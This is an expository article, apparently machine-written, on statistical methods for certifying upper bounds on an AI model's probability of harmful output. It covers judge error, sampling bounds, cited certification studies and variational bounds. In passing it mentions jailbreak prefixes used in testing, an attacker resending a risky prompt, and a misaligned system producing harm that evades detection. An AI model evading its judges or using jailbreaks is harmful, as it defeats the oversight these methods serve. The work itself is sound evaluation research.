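# Certified upper bounds on hazardous behaviour in AI models

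## What an upper bound on harmful behaviour would have to show

A certified upper bound on hazardous behaviour is a justified statement that the chance of a harmful output from an AI model, or the level of some dangerous ability, is no higher than a given number. Ordinary safety testing gives something weaker, because testers put a set of questions to the model and count the bad answers, and the count describes only the answers they saw. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial and then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for upper bounds on harmful behaviour, and *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) cites this call as a motive for its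 own work. Whether evidence meets that demand depends on exactly what the number bounds and for which inputs.

### The probability of an output

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product. For an output y made of tokens y₁ to y_L, written in reply to a prompt x,

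Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the full set of replies as a tree. Each node has a branch for every token in the vocabulary, each branch carries that token's probability, and each leaf is one complete reply. The leaves' probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 128 tokens, the tree has about 10⁶⁴⁰ leaves, which is too many to list.

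### The judge and the harm probability

A judge, which some papers call an oracle, decides which leaves count as harmful. It is a rule, classifier or person that labels each output harmful or harmless, and it can be as crude as a list of forbidden words. The harm probability for the prompt x is the sum of Pr(y | x) over the outputs y that the judge labels harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum query-risk. Jones and colleagues use "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces some target behaviour. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the complement, the total probability of acceptable outputs, so the harm probability is 1 minus that figure.

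A bound on this sum concerns outputs that the judge labels harmful, which may differ from outputs that are harmful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the formula that links the two. Let R be the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Flagged outputs are either correct detections or false alarms, so the rate at which the judge reports harm is

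R_J = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

If a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the true rate of harmful outputs is one in a million, the reported rate is 1.000089%. Nearly all of that is false alarms, and no valid upper bound on the reported rate alone can fall below 1%. The reported rate R_J is also at least TPR × R, where TPR is the fraction of harmful outputs the judge catches, so the true rate R is at most R_J / TPR. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, the upper bound on the true rate is twice the upper bound on the reported rate. If it misses nearly all of them, the bound is useless. This matters because, as Angell and colleagues point out, a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

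One remedy is to bound the judge's mistakes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives upper bounds on how often a judge disagrees with the correct label. The judge either flags a harmful output or makes an error by missing it, so the true probability of harm is at most the reported rate plus the error rate. This sum is useful only if the error bound is about as small as the harm probability being certified, which is a severe requirement when that probability is one in a million.

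Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) observe in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that safety depends on outcomes, and that the same output can cause harm or have no effect depending on how the system interacts with its surroundings. This matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools that turn their text into actions. A bound on harmful text applies to agents only if the judge can tell which texts will do damage.

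### One prompt, a distribution of prompts, every prompt

A bound on p(x), the harm probability of a single prompt x, applies only to that exact text. It does not cover a paraphrase, because a different prompt has a different tree of possible continuations.

The harm probability for a distribution of prompts D is the average of p(x) over prompts x drawn at random from D. The distribution might represent a chat service's ordinary traffic or a catalogue of attacks. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a claim about a distribution, because the space of possible prompts is too large to test exhaustively. An example is the claim that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 when the prompt comes from a stated set of harm-eliciting prompts. Such a claim can be true even if some prompts produce harm every time. If one prompt in a million always yields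 a harmful output and the others never do, the average is one in a million, but the harm probability for the worst prompt is 1.

Some distributional claims concern a share of prompts instead of an average. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when its harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and ask what fraction of a distribution is risky. This fraction can differ greatly from the average harm probability. If 1% of prompts are risky at a threshold of 10%, the average could be as low as about 0.1%, with the risky prompts just over the threshold and the rest harmless. It could also be as high as 10.9%, if the risky prompts always produce harm and the rest are at the threshold.

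A bound for every possible prompt limits the maximum of p(x), including on prompts that attackers have not yet invented. It implies the same bound for any single prompt or distribution of prompts, but a bound for one prompt or one distribution does not imply it. Emde and colleagues start with an "atomic certificate" for a single output y, which is a number ε_y such that Pr(y | x) ≤ ε_y for all prompts x. Adding up ε_y over every forbidden output would bound the total probability of harm for the worst prompt, but the forbidden set is too large to enumerate and too vague to describe precisely. They therefore define a "domain certificate", which requires only that each individual forbidden output has probability at most ε. The total probability of harm can still be much larger than ε, since a thousand forbidden outputs, each limited to one in a billion, can together reach one in a million.

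### Deterministic bounds, confidence bounds and estimates

Figures for the same quantity also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic bound follows from calculation alone, so it doesn't depend on chance. If someone has computed the probabilities of a set of outputs and the judge has labelled them, the resulting bound is true for that model and that judge.

A bound with stated confidence is computed from random samples, so there is a small, known chance that the samples are unrepresentative and the bound is false. For example, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) computes a number that the safety risk stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk is 1 minus the "safe" score given by a guardrail model (a classifier that screens outputs). The confidence applies to the procedure. If someone repeated it many times at 95% confidence, with fresh samples each time, at least 95% of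 the resulting bounds would be valid. A regulator with a thousand such bounds should therefore expect up to fifty to be false.

An estimate is a best guess and may be above or below the true value. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value, but this does not guarantee that any single estimate is at or above that value. For example, if a prompt has a harm probability of one in ten thousand and we estimate it by drawing 100 outputs and recording the harmful share, the estimate is zero about 99 times in 100. In nearly all the remaining cases it is 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the true value, but almost everyone who used this method would conclude that the prompt is harmless.

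These kinds of guarantee can be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues compute deterministic bounds for individual prompts drawn at random, then use them to make a statement about the whole prompt distribution that holds with stated confidence.

A bound becomes a certificate when it is stated with its conditions: the model, the prompts, the decoding settings, the judge and the confidence level. Decoding settings are the rules for drawing tokens, and changing them can greatly change the probability of harm. One of them, temperature (T), raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful continuation has probability 0.01 at T = 1 and the only alternative has probability 0.99. The harmful continuation's probability falls to about 0.0001 at T = 0.5 and rises to about 0.09 at T = 2. Wadhwa and colleagues restrict their guarantees to the exact weights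 they checked, the prompts they studied, temperature 1 and a maximum response length. Lamb and colleagues require the model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) and prompt distribution to stay unchanged between certification and use, so a developer who edits the system prompt needs a new certificate. Even when all its conditions hold, a certificate may be vacuous, for example if it states only that the probability of harm is at most 1, which is true of every model.

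### Why finding harm proves more than failing to find it

Suppose that someone has examined part of the tree for one prompt. Let h be the total probability of the outputs found harmful, g the total probability of those found harmless, and u the unresolved mass, the total probability of everything not yet examined. These add up to 1. The unexamined outputs might all be harmless or all be harmful, so

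h ≤ p(x) ≤ h + u = 1 − g.

Finding a harmful output of known probability raises the lower bound on the probability of harm by exactly that amount, however little of the tree of possible outputs has been explored. The upper bound falls only as outputs are shown to be harmless. If a search has cleared 90% of the probability and found a single harmful output with probability one in a billion, the probability of harm lies between one in a billion and one in ten. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require clearing at least 99.9999% of the total. A search for harmful outputs, however successful, therefore does not reduce the upper bound unless it also shows that other outputs are harmless. Nazeri and colleagues prove such lower bounds from a partly explored tree, and Wadhwa and colleagues remark that these bounds can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

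The shape of the tree adds to the imbalance. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful, so one harmful opening is enough to classify every leaf beyond it as harmful, but the leaves beyond a harmless opening still have to be checked because the next sentence may contain the harm.

An upper bound is harder to establish when the claim covers more prompts. One prompt with a high harm probability is enough to set a lower bound on the worst case, but an upper bound must also cover prompts that nobody has tried, which requires a general argument about the model. For a fixed distribution, randomly sampled prompts and outputs can replace an exhaustive search, though the resulting bound holds only at a given confidence level. A search guided by intuition does not provide such a bound, so if it finds no harm, the lower bound remains zero and the upper bound does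 not change.

### From a probability to a daily count

How small a harm probability has to be depends on how many queries the model answers. If it answers n queries a day, and the harm probability averaged over those queries is p, the expected number of harmful outputs a day is n × p. With a million queries a day and a harm probability of one in a million, the model produces one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but approximate this chance by n × p, which is accurate only when n × p is well below 1.

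Emde and colleagues derive the required probability from the number of forbidden outputs a deployer can tolerate. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so a deployer who can tolerate one forbidden output a year needs a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ per request, which the paper rounds to the order of 10⁻⁹. This target applies to the total probability of all forbidden outputs. The paper's domain certificate caps the probability of each output separately, so it meets the target only if there are few forbidden outputs or most of them have probabilities far below the cap. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, tolerating one harmful output a year requires a probability of harm below about 3 × 10⁻¹² per query.

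The discussion so far uses the average over real traffic, but an attacker's prompts are not typical of that traffic. Someone who finds a prompt with a one in a thousand probability of harm can send it repeatedly and expect success after about a thousand attempts, however low the average is over other people's queries. The relevant bound against an attacker is therefore the bound for the worst prompt.

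### Propensity and hazardous capability

The harm probability measures a propensity, which is how often a model does something harmful under given conditions. A hazardous capability is something the model can do that could contribute to serious harm, when someone tries hard to draw it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model can easily have a hazardous capability without the propensity to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

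Suppose a model attempts some harmful task in a share t of its runs and succeeds in a share c of those attempts. Successful harm then occurs in a share t × c of runs. A proof that t × c is at most one in a million is compatible with a fully capable model that almost never tries (c = 1, t = 10⁻⁶) or an incompetent one that always tries (c = 10⁻⁶, t = 1). The difference matters when conditions change. For example, further training that removes a model's refusals can push t towards 1 without changing c, which makes the capable model dangerous even though the original bound was correct.

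A bound on capability also does not limit propensity. A model that cannot design a working weapon may still give faulty instructions every time it is asked, and a judge that scores intent will label them all harmful. A verdict of "not capable" does not rule out successful harm either, because the definition of capability requires reliable success. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts hardly qualifies as capable, but with a million attempts a day it would succeed about a thousand times.

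Measuring capability is harder for a related reason. A model may do poorly on a test because of its propensity, meaning its tendency to act in a given way, rather than a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate. An upper bound on its persuasive ability has to rule out a higher score from better elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. As with outputs, one success proves that the ability is there, but a failure doesn't rule out success with an untried method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, holds that judging the likelihood of harm requires assessing both what a system can do and its propensity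 to do it. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), finds current tests generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It reports that some developers, whose safety thresholds depend on such tests, could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

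## Upper bounds from counting harmful outputs in random samples

The simplest way to get an upper bound is to draw outputs at random, have the judge label them, and count the harmful ones. Testers only need to query the model, so the method works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The statistics date from 1934, when C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard confidence interval for an unknown probability.

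### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Suppose testers draw a prompt from a distribution D, let the target model write one reply, and do this n times independently. Each reply is harmful with the same probability p, which is the average harm probability over D. The number X of harmful replies then follows the binomial distribution,

Pr(X = i) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i replies out of n. Say the testers observe m harmful replies. If p were large, so low a count would be unlikely. The upper bound p_U is the value of p at which a count of m or lower has probability exactly α, the chance of error that the testers accept:

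Σ (i = 0 to m) C(n, i) × p_Uⁱ × (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

If the harm probability were above p_U, the probability of observing m or fewer harmful outputs, where m is the observed count, would be less than α. The lower bound p_L is the value of p at which the probability of observing m or more is α. A two-sided 95% interval uses α = 2.5% for each bound.

The stated confidence is correct for every true value of p. The upper bound is false only if it falls below p, which happens only if the count is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower is under α. The bound is therefore false with probability at most α. The actual error rate is usually somewhat below α because counts are whole numbers.

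If none of the n replies is harmful, the sum has one term, and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)ⁿ = α. At 95% one-sided confidence,

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean samples the bound is 0.99%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean samples. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison: the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6 at 99% confidence and to 6.9 at 99.9%. A single harmful reply is more expensive, since it raises the numerator at 95% from 3 to 4.7, so one harmful reply among 3 million gives a bound of about 1.6 in a million.

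A good model can also fail the test. A model with a harm probability of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful replies in 3 million samples. To have a 90% chance of passing, its harm probability must be about 28 times lower than the bound the testers want to certify.

To show with 95% confidence that a service produces fewer than one harmful output a year, on average, testers need to sample about three years' worth of its traffic and find no harmful outputs. That is about a billion samples for the service in the previous section, which gets ten requests a second, and about a trillion for one that answers a billion queries a day.

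This bound requires independent samples. A tester who takes 1,000 prompts and samples 1,000 replies to each has a million replies but only 1,000 independent draws from D. If 0.3% of prompts always produced harm, a random set of 1,000 prompts would miss all of them about 5% of the time. So even if none of the million replies is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the average harm probability is about 0.3%, rather than the three in a million that a million independent draws would give.

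### Certificates for bias, conversations and driving

The best-known certificates of this kind for language models come from Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and they use small samples. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) measure bias with the group's LLMCert-B framework. They take prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned, put the same random prefix in front of each, and run a bias detector over the replies. The prefix is a string of random tokens, a scrambled mixture of known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its numerical representation inside the model. They used 250 sets of prompts about gender and professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. For each set and each kind of prefix, they drew 50 prefixes and computed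 a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of unbiased replies.

With jailbreak mixtures on the gender prompts, Mistral-7B's intervals for unbiased replies averaged 0.22 to 0.42, so the probability of a biased reply was between 0.58 and 0.78. The lower bound on bias is the more informative one, because it shows that the model gave biased replies more often than not. GPT-4's average interval for unbiased replies was 0.80 to 0.96. When the prefix was the main jailbreak in its original form, 99.9% of GPT-4's replies had passed, so a fixed set of test prompts had missed most of this weakness.

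For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama models, most of the averages were 0.92 or 0.93 to 1.0, so the only informative bound is the upper bound on bias, which is 7% or 8%. Fifty samples can't give a bound below 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%, even if none is biased. A model that gave biased replies once in a billion prompts would receive the same certificate. Some of the replies that passed were refusals, which the detector counts as unbiased. The detector for the gender prompts also agreed with human raters in only 76% of cases. If it erred at the same 24% rate on the certified prompts, adding that rate to the 7% bound on detected bias would give a bound of about 31% on bias as people see it.

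Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the same interval to whole conversations, in a framework they call C3LLM. The harmful event is that at least one reply in the conversation gives away a dangerous target, such as how to make a toxin. The main experiments cover 68 targets, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime. For each target they had language models write milder questions around it, kept 100, and linked questions of similar meaning into a graph. They then defined three ways of drawing a conversation:

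- *Random node* picks questions without regard to the links. In the main experiments it also puts a jailbreak in front of a question with probability 20%.
- *Graph path* follows the links, so that the conversation stays on a subject. One version may end on any question, and another has to end on one close to the harmful target.
- *Adaptive with rejection* favours questions closer to the target after the model answers, and more distant ones after it refuses.

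Each certificate is based on 50 conversations judged by GPT-4o. The highest median interval was 0.721 to 0.935, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random-node conversations. The paper's headline figure of a certified lower bound above 70% comes from this result. The lowest median interval was 0.000 to 0.071, for Nova Premier, a model from Amazon, where several of the paper's authors work. This is again the interval for 50 conversations with none harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.001 to 0.106 on chemical and biological targets under every distribution, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50.

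The lower bounds make these results useful, because they separate the models clearly and expose risks that simpler tests understate. In 157 of 160 cybercrime certificates, DeepSeek-R1's lower bound was more than five percentage points above the share of harmful answers found by asking the same questions individually. The upper bounds are much weaker, since learning that at most 7% of such conversations give away instructions for a cyberattack would hardly convince a developer that the model is safe.

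Lumos, from Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for this procedure. The user writes a short program that samples a scenario, queries the model and passes the reply to a judge. The program sets the number of samples and the error probability before sampling starts, and every sample begins from the same initial state, which keeps the samples independent. In one application, Chaudhary and colleagues generated road scenes in a driving simulator and asked yes-or-no questions of two models that read images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each from 200 samples, were as follows.

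| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

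The lower bounds on failure are again the most informative. Qwen2-VL answers the right-turn question wrongly in heavy rain with probability at least 90%. The road was clear in all these scenes, so the wrong answer was an unnecessary "no", though the authors call it a critical safety failure. Llava's result on stopping is more worrying. It was wrong at least 70% of the time in clear weather, and in one scene it told a car facing a barrier that the road was clear. Even the lowest upper bound on failure in the table, 11% for Llava's right turns in clear weather, is far too high for a driver.

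Lumos also accepts evidence other than yes-or-no labels. Ten of its certificates, about leaking private email addresses, use BEAVER, which computes bounds for a single prompt from the model's token probabilities, and average its results over 50 sampled prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the probability of no leak lay between 0.52 and 0.76 on average, so the informative result was a lower bound of 24% on leaks. This average combines three certificates in which the leak probability was at least 79% with seven in which the lower bound was zero. The averaging formula, an empirical Bernstein bound, adds a margin of 21 percentage points for 50 prompts even when all of them look perfectly safe, so none of these certificates could have put the leak probability below 21%.

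When the researchers sampled one reply per prompt, the share without leaks was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models tested, which would mean that leaks occur at most 6% of the time. They attribute the gap between this result and BEAVER's to decoding, because counting covers only the model's default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER covers all possible outputs.

### When the judge misses harm

The interval gives an upper bound U only on the rate of outputs that the judge flags. As the previous section showed, dividing U by the share s of harmful outputs that the judge catches gives a bound on the harm probability itself:

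p ≤ U / s.

If the judge flags none of n samples, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/(n × s), where s is the fraction of harmful outputs the judge catches. If a perfect judge would give a bound of one in a million, a judge that catches 80% of harmful outputs gives 1.25 in a million, and one that catches 1% gives one in ten thousand.

Testers can bound the share s by the same method. If the judge catches all of 59 independently chosen harmful outputs, s is at least 95% with 95% confidence. Either bound can be false, so the combined claim holds with only 90% confidence unless the testers make each bound stricter. The greater difficulty is finding the 59 outputs. They should be a random sample of the harmful outputs this model produces on these prompts, and if such outputs are one in a million, nobody has a collection of them. Testers instead use harmful outputs from other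 models or from jailbreaks, which the judge may be better at recognising.

False alarms loosen the bound, but people can recheck the flagged outputs and discard any that are harmless. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, they would have about 30,000 false alarms to read after 3 million samples. With this recheck, s must be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and people confirm as harmful.

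### When the prompts change

Deployment prompts rarely follow the test distribution. Let d(x) be the probability of a prompt x in testing and q(x) its probability in deployment, and suppose that q(x) ≤ k × d(x) for every prompt. The harm probability in deployment is then

Σ q(x) × p(x) ≤ k × Σ d(x) × p(x),

so the upper bound grows by the factor k. If testers spread their prompts evenly over ten topics, and half of the real traffic concerns one of them, k is 5, as long as the mix of prompts within each topic stays the same.

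If deployment includes prompts that could never have come up in the test, there is no such k, and the test alone gives no bound. A partial repair is available if someone can bound the share w of deployment traffic that consists of such prompts. In the worst case all of them cause harm, and together with the correction for the judge this gives

harm probability in deployment ≤ k × U / s + w.

The last term is usually the largest. If the test distribution left out a kind of query that makes up one in a thousand queries in deployment, the bound cannot fall below 0.1%, even after a trillion clean samples. The formula also doesn't help against an attacker, whose chosen prompt can be millions of times more likely than it was in the test. Forecasts for unseen prompts, such as those of Jones and colleagues, need a further assumption about how harm probabilities vary from prompt to prompt.

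Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is. The factor k is such a measure, but it requires knowing the probabilities of prompts before the service has any users.

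### Stopping early and picking the best run

The derivation of the interval assumes that testers choose n in advance and report whatever they find. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, a tester can certify a harm probability below 1% with 95% confidence from 299 samples with no harmful output, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each of these plans is valid by itself. But suppose the tester stops at 299 if there are no harmful outputs, otherwise continues to 473 and checks again, and if necessary checks once more at 628. A model whose harm probability is exactly 1% then has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three checks, rather than 5%, and each further check increases that chance.

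Picking the best of several runs does more damage. If a tester makes r independent runs and reports only the most favourable one, the chance that the reported bound is false can be as high as

1 − (1 − α)^r.

With 20 independent runs at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one gives an upper bound below the true rate of harmful outputs can reach 64%. The same problem arises when a developer tests 20 equally harmful versions of a model and releases the one that happened to produce no harmful outputs in its test.

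Testers can correct for repeated looks or runs by dividing the permitted error probability by the number they plan before testing. With 20 runs and a total permitted error of 5%, each run is allowed 0.25%. The upper bound after a run with no harmful outputs is then about 6/n, so each run needs only twice as many samples to restore the original bound. This works only if outsiders know how many runs there were, which they cannot learn from a published certificate alone.

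### The argument from software reliability

Thirty years ago, engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants debated whether testing could ever prove a very low failure rate. The target for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

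At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out what it would take to test for such a rate. They treat the program as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability p. If it receives K inputs per unit of time, the probability of at least one failure by time t is

1 − (1 − p)^(K × t) ≈ 1 − e^(−K × t × p).

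If a system's target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure must be 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. By the 3/n rule, they would need to test for three times as long, without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

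Butler and Finelli examined whether testers could do better by repairing faults as they find them and extrapolating the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as six faults were removed. On the most favourable reading of the trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

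A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Similarly, when a developer retrains a language model to prevent a harmful output, the weights change, so the earlier clean samples no longer count towards a bound.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They consider this exception irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Language models fall between these two cases. Developers can sample from thousands of copies at once, so collecting 3 million samples is feasible. But a popular model also receives an enormous number of queries, and a test covering three years of its traffic needs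 about as much computing power as serving that traffic.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini report that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the weak point had then moved to the test equipment and the test oracle, which is the counterpart of the judge. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They say the achievable level depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

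The standard reply to the pessimists is that tests need not be the only evidence. Design reviews, mathematical proofs and experience with similar systems can justify some confidence before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 1993 that combining such evidence supports stronger claims, but judged the gain too small to meet the most demanding targets. In 2011 they put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults.

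A small calculation shows what this can contribute. Suppose the earlier evidence justifies a 90% probability that the harm probability is exactly zero. After n clean samples, the probability that it exceeds some level ε is at most

0.1 × (1 − ε)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − ε)ⁿ).

For ε of one in a million, this drops below 5% after about 750,000 clean samples, a quarter of the number needed without prior evidence. For one in a billion it takes 750 million, so the prior evidence reduces the number of samples by a constant factor, but that number still grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the prior probability of perfection were 95%, no tests would be necessary, and the claim would rest entirely on the prior evidence.

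Perfection in this sense is also hard to claim for a language model. A standard model gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so it can produce any text within the length limit, including any harmful one. Decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens can make some texts impossible, but they do not specifically target harmful ones. A high probability of perfection is plausible only for a system with another component that blocks harmful outputs, and the prior evidence must then be about that component.

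## What variational bounds prove about harmful outputs

Testers who estimate the probability of harm by counting need only the model's replies, but they need millions of them when harm is rare. Testers who can also read the target model's token probabilities can instead have a second model write harmful replies, then compute how likely the target model was to write each one. They can use variational inference, a branch of statistics for approximating sums that are too large to calculate, to turn these probabilities into a bound on the overall probability of harm. A lower bound is the easiest to obtain.

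### The evidence lower bound

Fix one prompt. Let p(y) be the target model's probability of the output y and H the set of outputs that the judge labels harmful, so that the harm probability P(H) is the sum of p(y) over H. Take any proposal distribution q that produces only outputs in H. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) turns the sum into an average over draws from q:

P(H) ≥ Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = average under q of p(y)/q(y).

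The two sides are equal if q can produce every output in H. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

log P(H) ≥ average under q of [log p(y) − log q(y)].

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

For example, suppose a toy model gives a harmless output with probability 0.98, a harmful output A with probability 0.015 and a harmful output B with probability 0.005, so P(H) is 0.02. If the proposal always writes A, the weight is always 0.015, and the testers have proved that P(H) is at least 0.015. If it writes A and B equally often, the weights are 0.03 and 0.01, and the lower bound is 0.0173. If it writes A three times as often as B, both weights are 0.02 and the lower bound equals P(H).

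The last proposal is ideal because it matches the target model's own distribution over harmful outputs, p_H(y) = p(y)/P(H). Substituting P(H) × p_H(y) for p(y) in the ELBO gives

ELBO = log P(H) − KL(q‖p_H).

KL(q‖p_H), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log q(y) − log p_H(y). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the proposal that always writes A, the divergence is log(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288, which gives 0.02 × e^(−0.288) ≈ 0.015.

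P(H) does not depend on q, so a better search can only raise the lower bound towards it. The testers can't tell how far the bound is below P(H), because calculating the divergence requires P(H) itself. A search limited to A gives a lower bound of 0.015 however long it runs. The bound would be the same for a model that gave the harmless output a probability of only 0.5 and a third harmful output, C, a probability of 0.48.

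Training a proposal to maximise the ELBO makes such omissions likely, because the penalty for writing something outside H is infinite, while the penalty for never writing B is only 0.288. Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016) call this behaviour zero-forcing in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*.

In the toy model, anyone who has found A and B can add up their probabilities. The ELBO is more useful when there are too many harmful outputs to add. Suppose a prompt has 10³⁰ harmful replies, each with probability 10⁻³³, so that P(H) is 0.001. The probabilities of a thousand of these replies add up to only 10⁻³⁰. But if a proposal draws evenly from all 10³⁰, it gives each one a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so every draw has a weight of 10⁻³³/10⁻³⁰ = 0.001, equal to P(H).

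The ELBO is an average over all of q, but testers estimate it from samples. With 20 draws from the even split over A and B, there is a 13% chance that the estimate exceeds the true value of 0.02. The weights are never negative and their average is at most P(H), so by Markov's inequality the chance that a sampled average of the weights is c times P(H) or more is at most 1/c. Dividing the sampled average by 20 therefore gives a valid lower bound with 95% confidence, even from a single draw. The argument also holds if the proposal sometimes produces harmless outputs, as long as testers count those draws as zero when they average the weights.

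### How large the gap can be

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the gap for small language models, in settings where they could obtain the extra information needed. In one test, a model trained on children's stories continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a", and a classifier scored the continuation for toxicity. The best proposal came from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had a divergence of 0.98, so its ELBO would give a lower bound of about 38% of the true value.

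In another, much harder test, the proposal had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token continuation. The best of six methods had an average divergence of 13.27, which makes the lower bound about 580,000 times too low, and the worst had an average divergence of 60.93. A very small lower bound may therefore mean that harm is very rare or that the proposal is poor, and an ELBO calculated without the extra information can't be used to tell which.

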